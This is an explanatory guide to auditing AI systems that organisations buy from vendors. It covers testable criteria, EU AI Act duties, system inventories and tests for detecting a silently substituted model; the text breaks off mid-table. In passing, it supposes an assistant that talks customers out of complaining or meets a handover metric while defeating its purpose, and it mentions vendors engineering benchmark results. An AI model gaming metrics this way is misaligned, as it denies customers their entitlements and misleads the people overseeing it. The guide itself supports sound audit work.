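# Auditing deployed AI systems built by others: criteria, evidence, tests and tools

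## What auditing someone else's AI system involves

An auditor of an AI system systematically checks the system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion backed by evidence. Financial auditors have long worked this way, and hospitals, schools and government programmes have adopted the practice. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) describe AI auditing as young by comparison, without the standard tools, measures and expertise that auditors of accounts or conventional software have.

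Auditing is harder still when the organisation bought the system. Its auditors did not choose the training data, usually cannot read the code, and may have no right to question its developers, but they still have to report whether the system does what it should.

### Audit and its neighbours

Several other activities produce evidence about AI systems, and people in the field use their names loosely. *Evaluation* measures how well a system does something, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly. A score of 87% is a complete evaluation result even if nobody has decided whether 87% is enough. An audit needs that decision first. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that developers evaluate mostly before release, on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), and that suppliers can engineer a good result. Their examples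 are Volkswagen's emissions scandal and a 1990s case in which Pendragon Software, the maker of the CaffeineMark benchmark, accused Sun Microsystems of engineering its result on that test. An auditor should check a vendor's benchmark score, much as a financial auditor checks a figure from management.

*Validation* is checking whether a model suits a particular use. Specialists at the company that built it or the company that uses it normally do this before launch and again after large changes, and an auditor may later check whether they did it properly. *Certification* means that an authorised body examines a product or a management process against a published standard and issues a certificate that outsiders may rely on. Verma and colleagues explain that in the European Union, certain AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as biometric ones, need an assessment by a notified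 body. This is an independent organisation, appointed by a member state, that examines technical documentation and development procedures. *Monitoring* is repeated measurement of a system in use, which produces figures and alarms but no opinion. It is usually automatic and done by the people who run the system.

Researchers also disagree about what the word *audit* covers. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use it only for checks that look back at a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to establish what is wrong. They use *assurance* for work that also examines the processes behind those outcomes, continues through the system's whole life and aims at improvement. They borrow the distinction from business accounting where, in the account they follow, an audit verifies a company's statements and records, while assurance examines how the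 company produces them. They acknowledge that other researchers use *audit* for all of this. Vadlamani and colleagues also include monitoring, and want auditors to watch a deployed system continuously and estimate the risk that it is breaking a constraint, such as a fairness rule.

Here, *audit* covers both outcomes and processes. An auditor may do it once or repeatedly, for a regulator or for a manager who wants to fix problems. *Assurance* means the degree of confidence that an audit report justifies. The two terms are kept separate because an auditor can work for months and still be able to offer little assurance if the vendor refused to cooperate. Audits cover both outcomes and processes because, as Kim and colleagues put it, these are "complementary but incomplete signals" of quality. They do not try to show that good processes cause good outcomes, so an auditor who examined only one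 would have to guess about the other.

### Two systems to audit

Two invented cases will make the later steps concrete.

An insurer has bought a chat assistant that answers customers' questions about their claims. The vendor built it on another company's hosted language model and added written instructions, a store of policy documents from which the software fetches relevant passages, and a requirement that the assistant pass the conversation to a person when a customer complains.

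The *model* in this case is the trained mathematical function that turns one piece of text into another. The *AI system* is the model together with the data, instructions, software and people around it. This is wider than the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development definition that Kim and colleagues adopt, which covers a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Auditors need to consider the people too. If the assistant recognised every complaint but forwarded it to a mailbox that nobody opened, the model would pass any test even though the insurer was ignoring its customers.

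The second case is an employer that bought a tool to rank job applicants. The vendor trained a predictive model on past applications and their results. The model scores each new applicant, and recruiters see a list ordered by score. How far down the list recruiters read is part of the system, because an applicant in 200th place may get no human attention. Verma and colleagues count hiring systems among those that the AI Act treats as high-risk.

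### The parties

The insurer and the employer are *deployers*, organisations that put an AI system to use, whether or not they built it. A *vendor* supplies the system, or the model inside it. The employer has one vendor, while the insurer has two and may have no contract with the one that supplies the language model.

Inside the deployer, a data science team (if there is one) connects the product, adjusts its settings and monitors its metrics. A compliance officer turns laws and company policy into rules for its use and answers to management for whether staff follow them. The internal auditor is also employed by the deployer, but normally reports to the board or its audit committee and checks the work of the other two. In practice, these roles overlap. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, reported in February 2026 that 51% of audit functions advise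 management on AI governance or policy, which the same people may later have to audit. The figure comes from a survey about AI-enabled fraud that the IIA's research foundation ran with the software company AuditBoard among more than 370 North American audit leaders.

An outside auditor may be a firm hired by the *auditee*, the organisation whose system is under audit, or a journalist, academic or civil society group working without a contract. A hired firm's contract determines what it can see, while the others study the system through whatever access they can get. The difference matters to readers of a report because the auditee pays the hired firm but has no control over the others. Regulators are a third kind of outside auditor, since the law may let them demand documents and logs. Kim and colleagues use "third-party" for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system,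 which would include the hired firm.

Vadlamani and colleagues list what each kind of auditor can typically see. Internal teams have the most access, including full view of a model's internals, while outside researchers have the least and can only send inputs and read outputs. That order holds if the internal team works for the company that built the model. The insurer's internal auditor has the same access to the language model as an outside researcher, though she can also read the contract, interview staff and go through stored conversations.

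### Why an ordinary software audit does not carry over

Auditors have checked automated systems for decades, and one of their most useful shortcuts is to test a programmed rule only once. Suppose a payment program must block any invoice above €10,000 that lacks a second signature. The auditor finds the rule in the program's settings, submits a €12,000 invoice without a second signature and confirms that the program blocks it. If records show that nobody changed the program during the year, this one test supports a conclusion about every invoice in that year. The shortcut works because the rule is written down, the same input always gives the same output, the company controls changes to the program, and the requirement defines the correct result. Conventional software does not always meet these four conditions, and AI systems often meet none of them.

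The insurer's assistant learned to recognise complaints in training, which adjusts an enormous number of numerical weights until the model's outputs improve. Nobody wrote a rule for it. The vendor's instruction to pass complaints on is text in the model's input, which makes the model more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it. The model may or may not treat "I have written three times now and I am still waiting" as a complaint. The ranking tool is similar. An engineer can read exactly how the program multiplies and adds to reach a score and still not know how a two-year gap in employment affects an applicant's place on the list.

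An assistant can also give different answers to the same question, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text and the software usually picks one by a weighted random draw. An assistant that misses one complaint in twenty will pass a single test 95% of the time. The ranking tool varies less, since a fixed version of a scoring model normally gives the same application the same score every time, but one applicant's score is still weak evidence about the next applicant's.

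Components also change without notice to the insurer, as when the company behind the language model updates it or the vendor edits the instructions. Even a system that nobody alters can still go wrong because the conditions around it change. Vadlamani and colleagues describe data that shift over time, users who adapt to a system's outputs, and unforeseen uses. For example, a ranking tool whose training data predate chatbots now scores cover letters that chatbots wrote.

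The lack of a complete specification is probably the hardest of these problems to fix. Nobody can list every claims question in advance with its acceptable answers, and "fair" has several meanings that can conflict. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica, working without a contract, found that false positives (people marked as likely to reoffend who then did not) were disproportionately common among Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score stood for the same likelihood of reoffending in each racial group. Verma and colleagues cite ProPublica's work as revealing systemic racial bias. Vadlamani and colleagues treat the episode as a dispute over specification, in which two analyses of the same data reached opposite conclusions because they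 assumed different notions of fairness. The second reading is more useful to an auditor, because unless the parties accept a criterion beforehand, an auditor of the ranking tool can produce a damaging figure and the vendor can answer with a reassuring one that is equally correct.

AI systems can still be audited. Verma and colleagues distinguish *auditability*, whether a system can be checked independently and systematically against standards, from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how it reaches its decisions). Transparency and explainability help, but a system with little of either can be auditable if its documents, data trails and logs are good enough. Nobody at the insurer can explain why the model produced a particular sentence, but if the insurer stores every conversation, an auditor can count the complaints that never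 reached a person.

### How much of this work auditors do now

*AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their plans. The Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2027* is based on a survey of 797 heads of internal audit and senior internal auditors in Europe, conducted in March and April 2026. Of these, 57% had increased their coverage of "digital disruption, new technologies and AI" since the previous year's plan. This was the largest rise for any of the sixteen risks listed, but it started from a low base, and the category is broader than AI. Respondents ranked the category second for severity, twelfth for the adequacy of their audit coverage, and last for the maturity of their organisations' risk management. The pattern was similar worldwide a year earlier. In The IIA's *New report reveals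 geopolitical uncertainty and digital disruption risks on the rise*, which drew on more than 4,000 audit leaders, 48% named digital disruption as a top risk and 32% named it as an audit priority.

Figures on auditors' own use of AI are higher and easy to confuse with these. Gartner (2026) polled 161 chief audit executives in May 2026, and 93% reported some use of AI, meaning tools for tasks such as planning audits and writing reports.

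Klokner (2026) writes in *AI in the Audit Room* that most organisations now have an AI policy but "far fewer" test whether it works. In a poll of more than 3,400 professionals by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, 38% reported a formal, comprehensive policy, up from 28% in 2025, and 30% reported a limited one (ISACA, 2026). This suggests that at most about two-thirds of organisations have a policy to test.

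One in four executives told Workiva, which sells reporting and audit software, that internal audit had found mistakes in AI outputs after the organisation had shared them with its board or outsiders, as Hodge reported. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) gives the share as 26%, apparently from the same survey, and reports that 84% trust AI to be accurate. These figures count executives, so they don't measure how often mistakes occur, but they do show that internal audit caught errors that earlier checks had missed.

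Many organisations use AI they bought from others. In Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) of 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders, about 43% said their organisations had third-party compliance platforms with AI features, roughly a third had custom-built tools, and only 25.5% used AI with what they considered strong governance. In a 2025 survey for Optro's *Focus on the future 2026*, only 28% of 213 internal audit leaders trusted their teams to audit AI risks effectively. Both konaAI and Optro sell software to these professions and benefit from their worries, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Optro also reported that 63% of organisations had not yet defined a formal risk appetite (how much risk they will accept) or a governance framework for AI. An auditor in one of those organisations has to get someone to decide what the system should do before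 she can check whether it does.

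## Turning "behaves as intended" into criteria that can be tested

The buyer and the vendor of an AI system can intend different things by it, and neither may intend what the law requires. The insurer bought its assistant to answer questions cheaply and wants few conversations to reach its staff. The vendor may have promised that the assistant resolves 80% of enquiries on its own. The law may oblige the insurer to answer complaints by a deadline. A customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refused is entitled to the money, whatever the insurer or vendor intended. If the assistant talks that customer out of complaining, the insurer saves money and the vendor's resolution rate goes up, but nobody reviews the refusal.

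An auditor needs to record whose intention each criterion reflects. Legal duties and customers' entitlements come first, because the insurer can't waive them. Within those limits, the insurer may decide what it wants from the assistant. The vendor's claims matter because the insurer relied on them when it bought the assistant, but an assistant can meet all of them and still fail the insurer's customers.

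Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, show what happens when auditors skip this step. They examined five audits of STRmix, a program that American forensic laboratories use to assess whether a suspect's DNA is in a crime-scene sample. The Maryland State Police laboratory measured false positives (results pointing to someone whose DNA was not in the sample) of up to 1.3% and false negatives of up to 16%, and concluded that the program performed "as expected". A prosecutor and a defence lawyer might well disagree about whether those rates are acceptable. None of the five reports mentioned the needs of the laboratories' customers.

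### The parts of a criterion

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) defines audit criteria as conditions that an auditor can verify or observe, and that allow "an unambiguous opinion" on whether the system meets them. The paper derives a set of these criteria from New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools. To support such an opinion, a criterion has to specify a behaviour, the population of cases it covers, a measure, a threshold, and what happens if the system misses it.

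If one of these is missing, the auditee can usually explain away a bad result. ASB 018, the American standard for auditing DNA analysis programs like STRmix, requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" what happens when an analyst misjudges how many people's DNA a sample contains. Neither requirement rules out any result. All five audit reports that Jin and colleagues examined said that the program's scores for people whose DNA was present "should be high", but none gave a figure that would have been too low. Jin and colleagues read the standard as permissively as they could. Three of the audits predate it, and only one laboratory claimed to follow it, so the study is better evidence that the standard allows vague criteria than that it causes laboratories to use them.

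### From a policy sentence to a test

Suppose the insurer's policy says: "The assistant handles complaints properly." No transcript could contradict this, because a manager can always call what happened proper.

The first job is to name the *behaviour*. The insurer might define a complaint as any message in which a customer expresses dissatisfaction with its service or decisions, whether or not the word "complaint" appears. "I have written three times now and I am still waiting" then counts. "Handles" covers two behaviours, which need separate criteria: the assistant passes the conversation to the complaints team before the conversation ends, and someone on that team replies within two working days. (For rules about the order of events, engineers can also use temporal logic, a formal notation that software can check against logs.)

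ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work that Lam and colleagues cite, lists relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability as the characteristics of suitable criteria. Reliability is easy to check by having two reviewers apply the definition to the same 50 transcripts. If they disagree about ten of them, the definition needs more work.

The *population* is every customer conversation in a calendar quarter, in every language the insurer offers, including those that customers abandon halfway. Test cases should also reach the system the way real ones do. Two of the STRmix audits left out a source of error by giving the program the true number of people in each sample, which an analyst has to estimate in real cases. When the New York City laboratory used its analysts' estimates, they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several false negatives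 occurred in such samples.

The *measure* is the fraction of complaints that the assistant hands over. If the insurer counts only the conversations that the assistant labelled as complaints, the assistant may score 100% however many it overlooks. Reviewers therefore have to find the complaints independently, by reading a sample of all conversations, and then check the logs to see whether each one was handed over.

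The insurer sets the *threshold* at 95%. It also has to decide whether to presume that the assistant meets it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that keeps to a starting presumption until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The paper compares this with legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. In a small test, the presumption can decide the outcome. An assistant that misses 5% of complaints, and so just meets the threshold, would miss two or more in a test of 20 complaints about 26% of the time, so two misses are weak evidence that an assistant falls short. But the same assistant would catch all 20 about 36% of the time, so a perfect score is also weak evidence that an assistant meets the threshold. Missed complaints harm customers, so it seems right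 that the insurer should have to prove compliance.

The last part is the *consequence*. After several false negatives, the Colorado laboratory advised its analysts to "exhibit caution", which commits nobody to anything. The insurer needs an action, a deadline and someone responsible for it. It should also keep the results for each criterion separate, since one overall compliance score does not tell anyone what to repair, as Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, point out. The finished criterion could read:

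> In each calendar quarter, the assistant passes at least 95% of complaints, as identified by trained reviewers, to the complaints team before the conversation ends. The insurer must show this with 95% confidence. If it cannot, the head of customer service adds a complaint button to every conversation within ten working days and orders a retest. If the measured rate is below 85%, she withdraws the assistant until a retest succeeds.

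If reviewers find 400 complaints and the logs show handovers for 368 of them, the rate is 92% and the assistant fails.

The auditor may help draft this, but management should approve it before anyone runs the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends pre-registration, which means fixing the questions, metrics and conditions for success before the results are known. Otherwise an insurer that sees a result of 92% may then set the pass mark at 90%.

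### Criteria from the law

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act divides duties between the deployer and the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for which the Act sets no number. They must also tell deployers, in the instructions for use, the level of accuracy to expect and the metrics used to measure it.

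According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow those instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people with the authority to oversee it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The employer with the ranking tool would also have to tell applicants about it.

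This division gives the employer's auditor some criteria she can test directly. If the vendor declares 90% accuracy, she can test that figure on the employer's own applicants. Other duties must first be made testable. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator, explains that providers build the means of human oversight and deployers appoint the people who carry it out. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, asks for more proof of this oversight than an organisational chart: a named reviewer, their decision authority, the trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) extracts 14 requirements from the Act for a workshop with developers. It also notes that certification under ISO/IEC 42001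 covers an organisation's processes, while the Act's requirements apply to each system.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow were late. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, sets out the new dates. The main ones are:

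| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the new ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
| Support staff's AI literacy | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; since July 2026 no duty to ensure a sufficient level |
| Rules for general-purpose models | Model providers | 2 August 2025 |
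| Transparency towards users and the public (Article 50) | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking synthetic content from systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety laws (Annex I) | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

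A system already in use when the high-risk rules start is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The private employer's ranking tool could therefore remain exempt well after December 2027. Its auditor should find out when the tool went into service and track design changes.

The insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk. For insurance, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. Insurers that use AI for those purposes will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, according to VDE, a German engineering association. An assistant that only answers questions about claims does not assess risk or set prices. Article 50 still applies to it, so customers must be told that they are talking to an AI system unless this is obvious.

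Other rules already apply to deployers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to assess the risks to people's rights before it begins high-risk processing of their data, and to describe how it will address them. An auditor can turn each measure it describes into a criterion. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal institutions that use such systems. When Cen and Alur described it in 2024, institutions had to answer 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation before putting a system into production, and to test for unintended bias.

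### Criteria that go wrong

A criterion can have all its parts and still be a bad one. Suppose the assistant hands over 960 of 1,000 complaints, which is above 95%, but only 20 of the 50 written in Polish. The average hides this 40% success rate because Polish complaints make up only 5% of the total. CERRE suggests that standards could require separate results for relevant subgroups, and the insurer can do the same by setting a minimum for each language. However, someone must first identify which groups to test. Forensic laboratories often receive samples that mix the DNA of relatives, which are more likely to produce false positives, yet three of the five STRmix audits apparently did not set out to test them.

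For the ranking tool, the employer must also choose what equal treatment means. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) names two common measures. *Statistical parity* requires the tool to select the same share of each group, and *equalized odds* requires error rates to be equal across groups, both for qualified applicants and for unqualified ones. If 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified and 30 of 100 in another, a tool that shortlists exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equalized odds but fails statistical parity. Either test may require data on ethnicity or health that the employer does not normally hold. The 2026 amendments let deployers process such data to detect bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards, and do not require anyone to check for bias.

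Some thresholds are chosen without a good reason. The insurer may have picked 95% only because it sounded strict. CERRE proposes a minimum for high-risk systems that would also work here. The system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as an existing technical system if that is better and in common use. If the insurer's staff used to recognise 97% of complaints, 95% is too low. CERRE considers whether AI should have to outperform the people it replaces, since it brings new risks, but finds that hard to implement and interprets the Act as requiring only the state of the art. The minimum can't be set this way when the task is new or nobody can establish the right answer. In those cases, CERRE proposes accuracy high enough to avoid causing risks to users, which has to be judged case by case. An auditor can still ask who made that judgement and what harm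 they thought a miss would cause.

An assistant can also meet a criterion while defeating its purpose. It could reach 100% by passing every conversation to the complaints team, which would overwhelm the team with routine questions, so the insurer needs a second criterion that limits unnecessary handovers. The insurer also needs the two-day reply criterion, because otherwise the assistant could pass by sending complaints to a mailbox that nobody reads. Legal checklists have the same weakness. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* includes the yes/no check "The system has documented its accuracy, error rates and limits," which a very inaccurate system passes if someone has documented how inaccurate it is.

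Criteria are hardest to write for an assistant whose uses nobody can list. Customers will ask the insurer's assistant for legal advice, or whether to see a doctor. The insurer can still write prohibitions that cover any conversation, such as never telling a customer that a claim is approved unless the claims database shows an approval. It can also state the range of uses it has tested and keep the assistant to that range. Courts have enforced similar limits on forensic software. Jin and colleagues cite two American federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, in which judges excluded a program's results because the samples lay outside the range the laboratory had validated.

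### Auditing without a standard

Cen and Alur describe AI auditing as evaluation against predetermined criteria, and Lam and colleagues want those criteria to be standardised and public. On this view, an investigation that begins without criteria is not an audit. Investigators can't determine whether a system has failed without criteria, and if they choose the criteria after seeing the data, they can nearly always find one that the system doesn't meet.

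This would leave many auditors with little to do if it were applied strictly. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which favours predefined criteria, acknowledges that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for the most advanced AI systems. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a study of audit tools and the people who use them, identified 75 statements of principle and similar documents. But only 8% of the tools meant to help auditors identify standards included any code or data, whereas most tools in every other category did. One auditor described having to piece criteria together from open-source tools.

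*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) goes further and defends informal audits without fixed standards. Standards take a long time to write, new products may not fit them, and companies can look for loopholes in them. Outsiders with limited access can start examining a new system immediately. Lam and colleagues accept that outside investigators without proper access uncover real flaws, though they don't call this work auditing.

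Much of the disagreement disappears once the auditor says what kind of conclusion she wants to reach. She needs criteria fixed in advance to certify that the assistant complies, but not to discover that it shows customers other people's medical documents. Data protection law already forbids that, even if nobody at the insurer thought to test for it.

Other discoveries fall under no standard. She might notice, for example, that the assistant gives shorter answers to customers who make spelling mistakes. She can report this as an observation and ask the insurer to adopt a criterion. If it does, she should test the assistant against that criterion on new conversations, because the ones that suggested the pattern are bound to show it again. If the insurer declines, she can report that too.

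## Establishing what is deployed and which model is running

Once the insurer has decided what its assistant must do, its auditor first needs to find out which AI systems the company has. She then has to find out what the assistant consists of and whether it still runs the model that was tested.

### The inventory

An *inventory* is a list of the AI systems an organisation uses. The entry for the insurer's assistant could look like this:

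| Field | Entry | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | She receives the findings and can order changes |
| Purpose | Answers questions about claims, passes on complaints | It determines which criteria apply |
| Vendor | The assistant's vendor, and the company that hosts the language model | It shows whose cooperation the audit depends on |
| Model version | Full version name and the date it went into service | It ties each test result to a version |
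| Data | Customer messages, policy documents, claims records | It shows which privacy rules apply and what else could alter the answers |
| People affected | Policyholders with a claim, in every language offered | It shows which groups to test |

New York's experience suggests that even a much simpler list is hard to compile. In April 2025 State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how four state agencies had used AI since 2019. Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) reports that the state's technology office still had no inventory more than a year after issuing its AI policy, which left agencies free to decide what counted as responsible use. According to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, the Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight,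 contrary to what the technology office had determined. The prison department used AI to monitor inmates' phone calls without any plan to measure its error rate. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025) reports that the auditors could not verify the vendor's claim to reduce bias.

The state then had its agencies report their own systems. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, found that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had listed anything, for a total of 19 tools. The lists omitted the facial recognition software in use since 2010, the State Police's use of the threat-monitoring service Dataminr, and the chatbots of at least seven county social services departments. The technology office had not validated the entries, and its director told a budget hearing that he guessed the list was "smaller than it should be".

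New York City has had similar trouble. The Comptroller audited its AI governance in 2023 and published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had partially implemented each of his three recommendations, but its agencies still did not report clearly on the tools they used. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) explains that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools and still had no complete inventory. The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of tools, which is progress but does not show that the list is complete.

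Self-reporting can fail even when everyone is honest, because people may not know that a product contains AI or that a rule covers it. New York State asked agencies to report systems that directly affect the public, but not purely internal tools. A policy specialist told Zou that agencies could reasonably disagree about whether software that prioritises permit applications counts. Agencies could also ask to withhold sensitive systems, so a reader can't tell whether a missing system is exempt, secret or forgotten. Inventories can also miss AI used by contractors. One agency had publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers, but did not appear in the inventory. Managers also have little reason to report a system, since they may then have to assess its risks and will probably face no consequences if they forget to list it.

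Zou found missing systems by comparing the inventory with contract records and the agencies' own publicity. An auditor inside a company can also use supplier payments, expense claims, sign-in records and network traffic to AI services. She should also check products the company bought years ago, because vendors add AI features in updates. It is better to ask managers which software sorts, scores, drafts or recommends anything than whether they use AI.

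She then needs to look for each system listed in the inventory to check that the entries are accurate. To find systems the inventory omits, she also needs to start from another source, such as software contracts. Suppose she reviews 60 contracts and finds nine that involve AI. If the inventory lists only six of those nine, it probably omits many others too.

### Where the system begins and ends

The *system boundary* separates the components, data and people that an audit covers from those it leaves out. The insurer's auditor can draw the boundary for complaints by following one from the customer's message to the reply and noting everything it passes through: the chat window, the vendor's instructions, the language model, the software that forwards conversations, the complaints team's mailbox and the person who opens it. If she can't examine one of these, her report should say so.

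An assistant can fail even if all its components pass when tested separately. Suppose a handover takes three steps: the model recognises the complaint, the model writes a handover request in the format the software expects, and the software delivers the request before the conversation ends. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and the failures are independent, every step would pass a 95% threshold, but the assistant would hand over only about 91% of complaints (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97).

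The assistant can also fail when every component works as intended. For example, a customer might complain in her last message and then close the window. The model correctly identifies the complaint, but the vendor designed the forwarding software to act only on open conversations, so the complaint isn't forwarded. The complaints team answers everything in its mailbox within two days, but it never receives this complaint. Only a test that runs from the customer's first message to the team's reply would find the problem.

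Engineers call the joining of components *system integration*, and the aerospace industry has audited it since the 1960s. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for equivalent audits of AI. They screened 4,259 documents, most from database searches in November 2024, and kept 58 that focused on integration.

They distinguish three kinds of integration. *Inter-component* integration connects parts of one system, such as the insurer's language model and its forwarding software. *System-environment* integration connects a system to the people and organisation around it, such as the complaints team. *Multi-system* integration connects two or more AI systems, usually when one company builds a product on another's general-purpose model, as the insurer's vendor did.

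Developers took part in 47% of the audits, domain experts and people described as auditors in 45% each, end users in 40% and outside vendors in 26%. In about two-thirds of the documents, several roles shared the work, and it was often unclear who was responsible for the result.

More worryingly, while 69% of these audits assessed technical performance, only 10% checked whether connected parts were compatible, 9% whether each part of a process had everything it needed, and 7% whether someone had clear authority over decisions. Many documents presented the model's accuracy as if it were the whole system's. Links between companies received the least attention, and model providers rarely worked with the companies that built on their models to trace a fault through the whole chain. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The search relied on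 academic databases, so companies may be doing better in audits they never publish. Still, an auditor will find few ready-made methods for auditing the insurer's handovers.

### When the model changes behind the same name

The insurer can't see the language model itself. The company that hosts it can retrain it, replace it, send some requests to a cheaper model, or *quantize* it (compress it by storing its weights less precisely). These changes may be innocent, and some improve the service. But after any of them, earlier test results may no longer describe the system customers use.

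This is easy to check for the employer's ranking tool. The auditor keeps 200 old applications with their scores and has the tool score them again before each audit. The tool normally gives the same application the same score, so any difference means something has changed.

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. Asking the assistant which model it runs on is no better. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains that such questions don't detect differences in size, version or compression. The auditor has to compare many answers from the interface with many from a *reference*, a source she trusts to be the right model, and test whether the two *distributions* of outputs are equal.

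Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the approach against which researchers have measured most later tests. It goes like this:

1. The auditor chooses prompts, such as 25 short passages to continue. She collects about ten completions of each from the reference and ten from the interface, using the same settings.
2. She compares completions of the same prompt in pairs, and counts the positions where both have the same *token* (a word or piece of a word).
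3. She averages the counts for pairs within the reference, pairs within the interface, and mixed pairs with one completion from each. The distance between the two sources is the reference average plus the interface average, minus twice the mixed average.
4. She shuffles the completions between the two groups at random and recalculates the distance, many times over. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the sources differ.

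Suppose two completions from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but mixed pairs, with one completion from each source, agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sources were the same model, mixed pairs would also agree at about 12 positions and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations with ten completions per prompt, the test had a median *power* (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial interfaces that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the interfaces differed from the weights Meta had released, some by more than an entirely different model would have.

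Later work, however, found that the test could miss real changes and raise false alarms. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried it on compressed versions of smaller models, and its power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%. They also found large distances between copies of the same model, even from a reputable provider.

### Four newer tests

In the *rank-based uniformity test*, Zhu and colleagues send each prompt once to the interface and 100 times to their own copy of the claimed model. They score each response by how far down the claimed model's list of likely next tokens its tokens fall, then rank the interface's response among the 100 local ones. If both are the same model, these ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest over 100 prompts. Bunched ranks suggest a different model. The test works with ordinary questions, which a vendor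 would find hard to recognise as a test, but it requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requires only paid access to the developer's official service. It asks for obscure numerical facts at the edge of what the model knows. Most models get well-known facts right, and a model's answers about very obscure facts keep changing, so neither kind helps identify the model. The test uses questions in between, which the model answers consistently, sometimes wrongly, and which other models often answer differently. It first measures how often the official service's answers differ from its own earlier ones, then flags an interface whose answers differ from those earlier ones significantly more often.

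*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that prompts a model for random numbers or strings. Language models produce some digits and sequences too often, and these differ between models, so a classifier can learn to tell the models apart. An auditor using IRIS needs a trusted source of the claimed model and, to identify any model substituted for it, samples from likely candidates. IRIS can also estimate what share of requests went to the substitute.

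*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that also requires the model's weights. The test measures how surprising each response would be if the claimed model had written it, and counts those that are far too surprising. The paper focuses mainly on honest vendors whose settings differ from the auditor's.

| Test | Needs | Size of one audit | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
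| Rank-based uniformity (Zhu and colleagues) | Model weights, known settings | 100 requests, plus 100 local responses per prompt | 39–64% for 4-bit compression and 5–13% for 8-bit, averaged over all shares of substituted requests | 6–9% for the same model on other hardware |
| KBF (Fang and colleagues) | Official service | 105–681 questions, in batches of up to ten | All 155 complete substitutions by a cheaper or similarly priced model | 0 of 16, and 0 of 28 in a later round |
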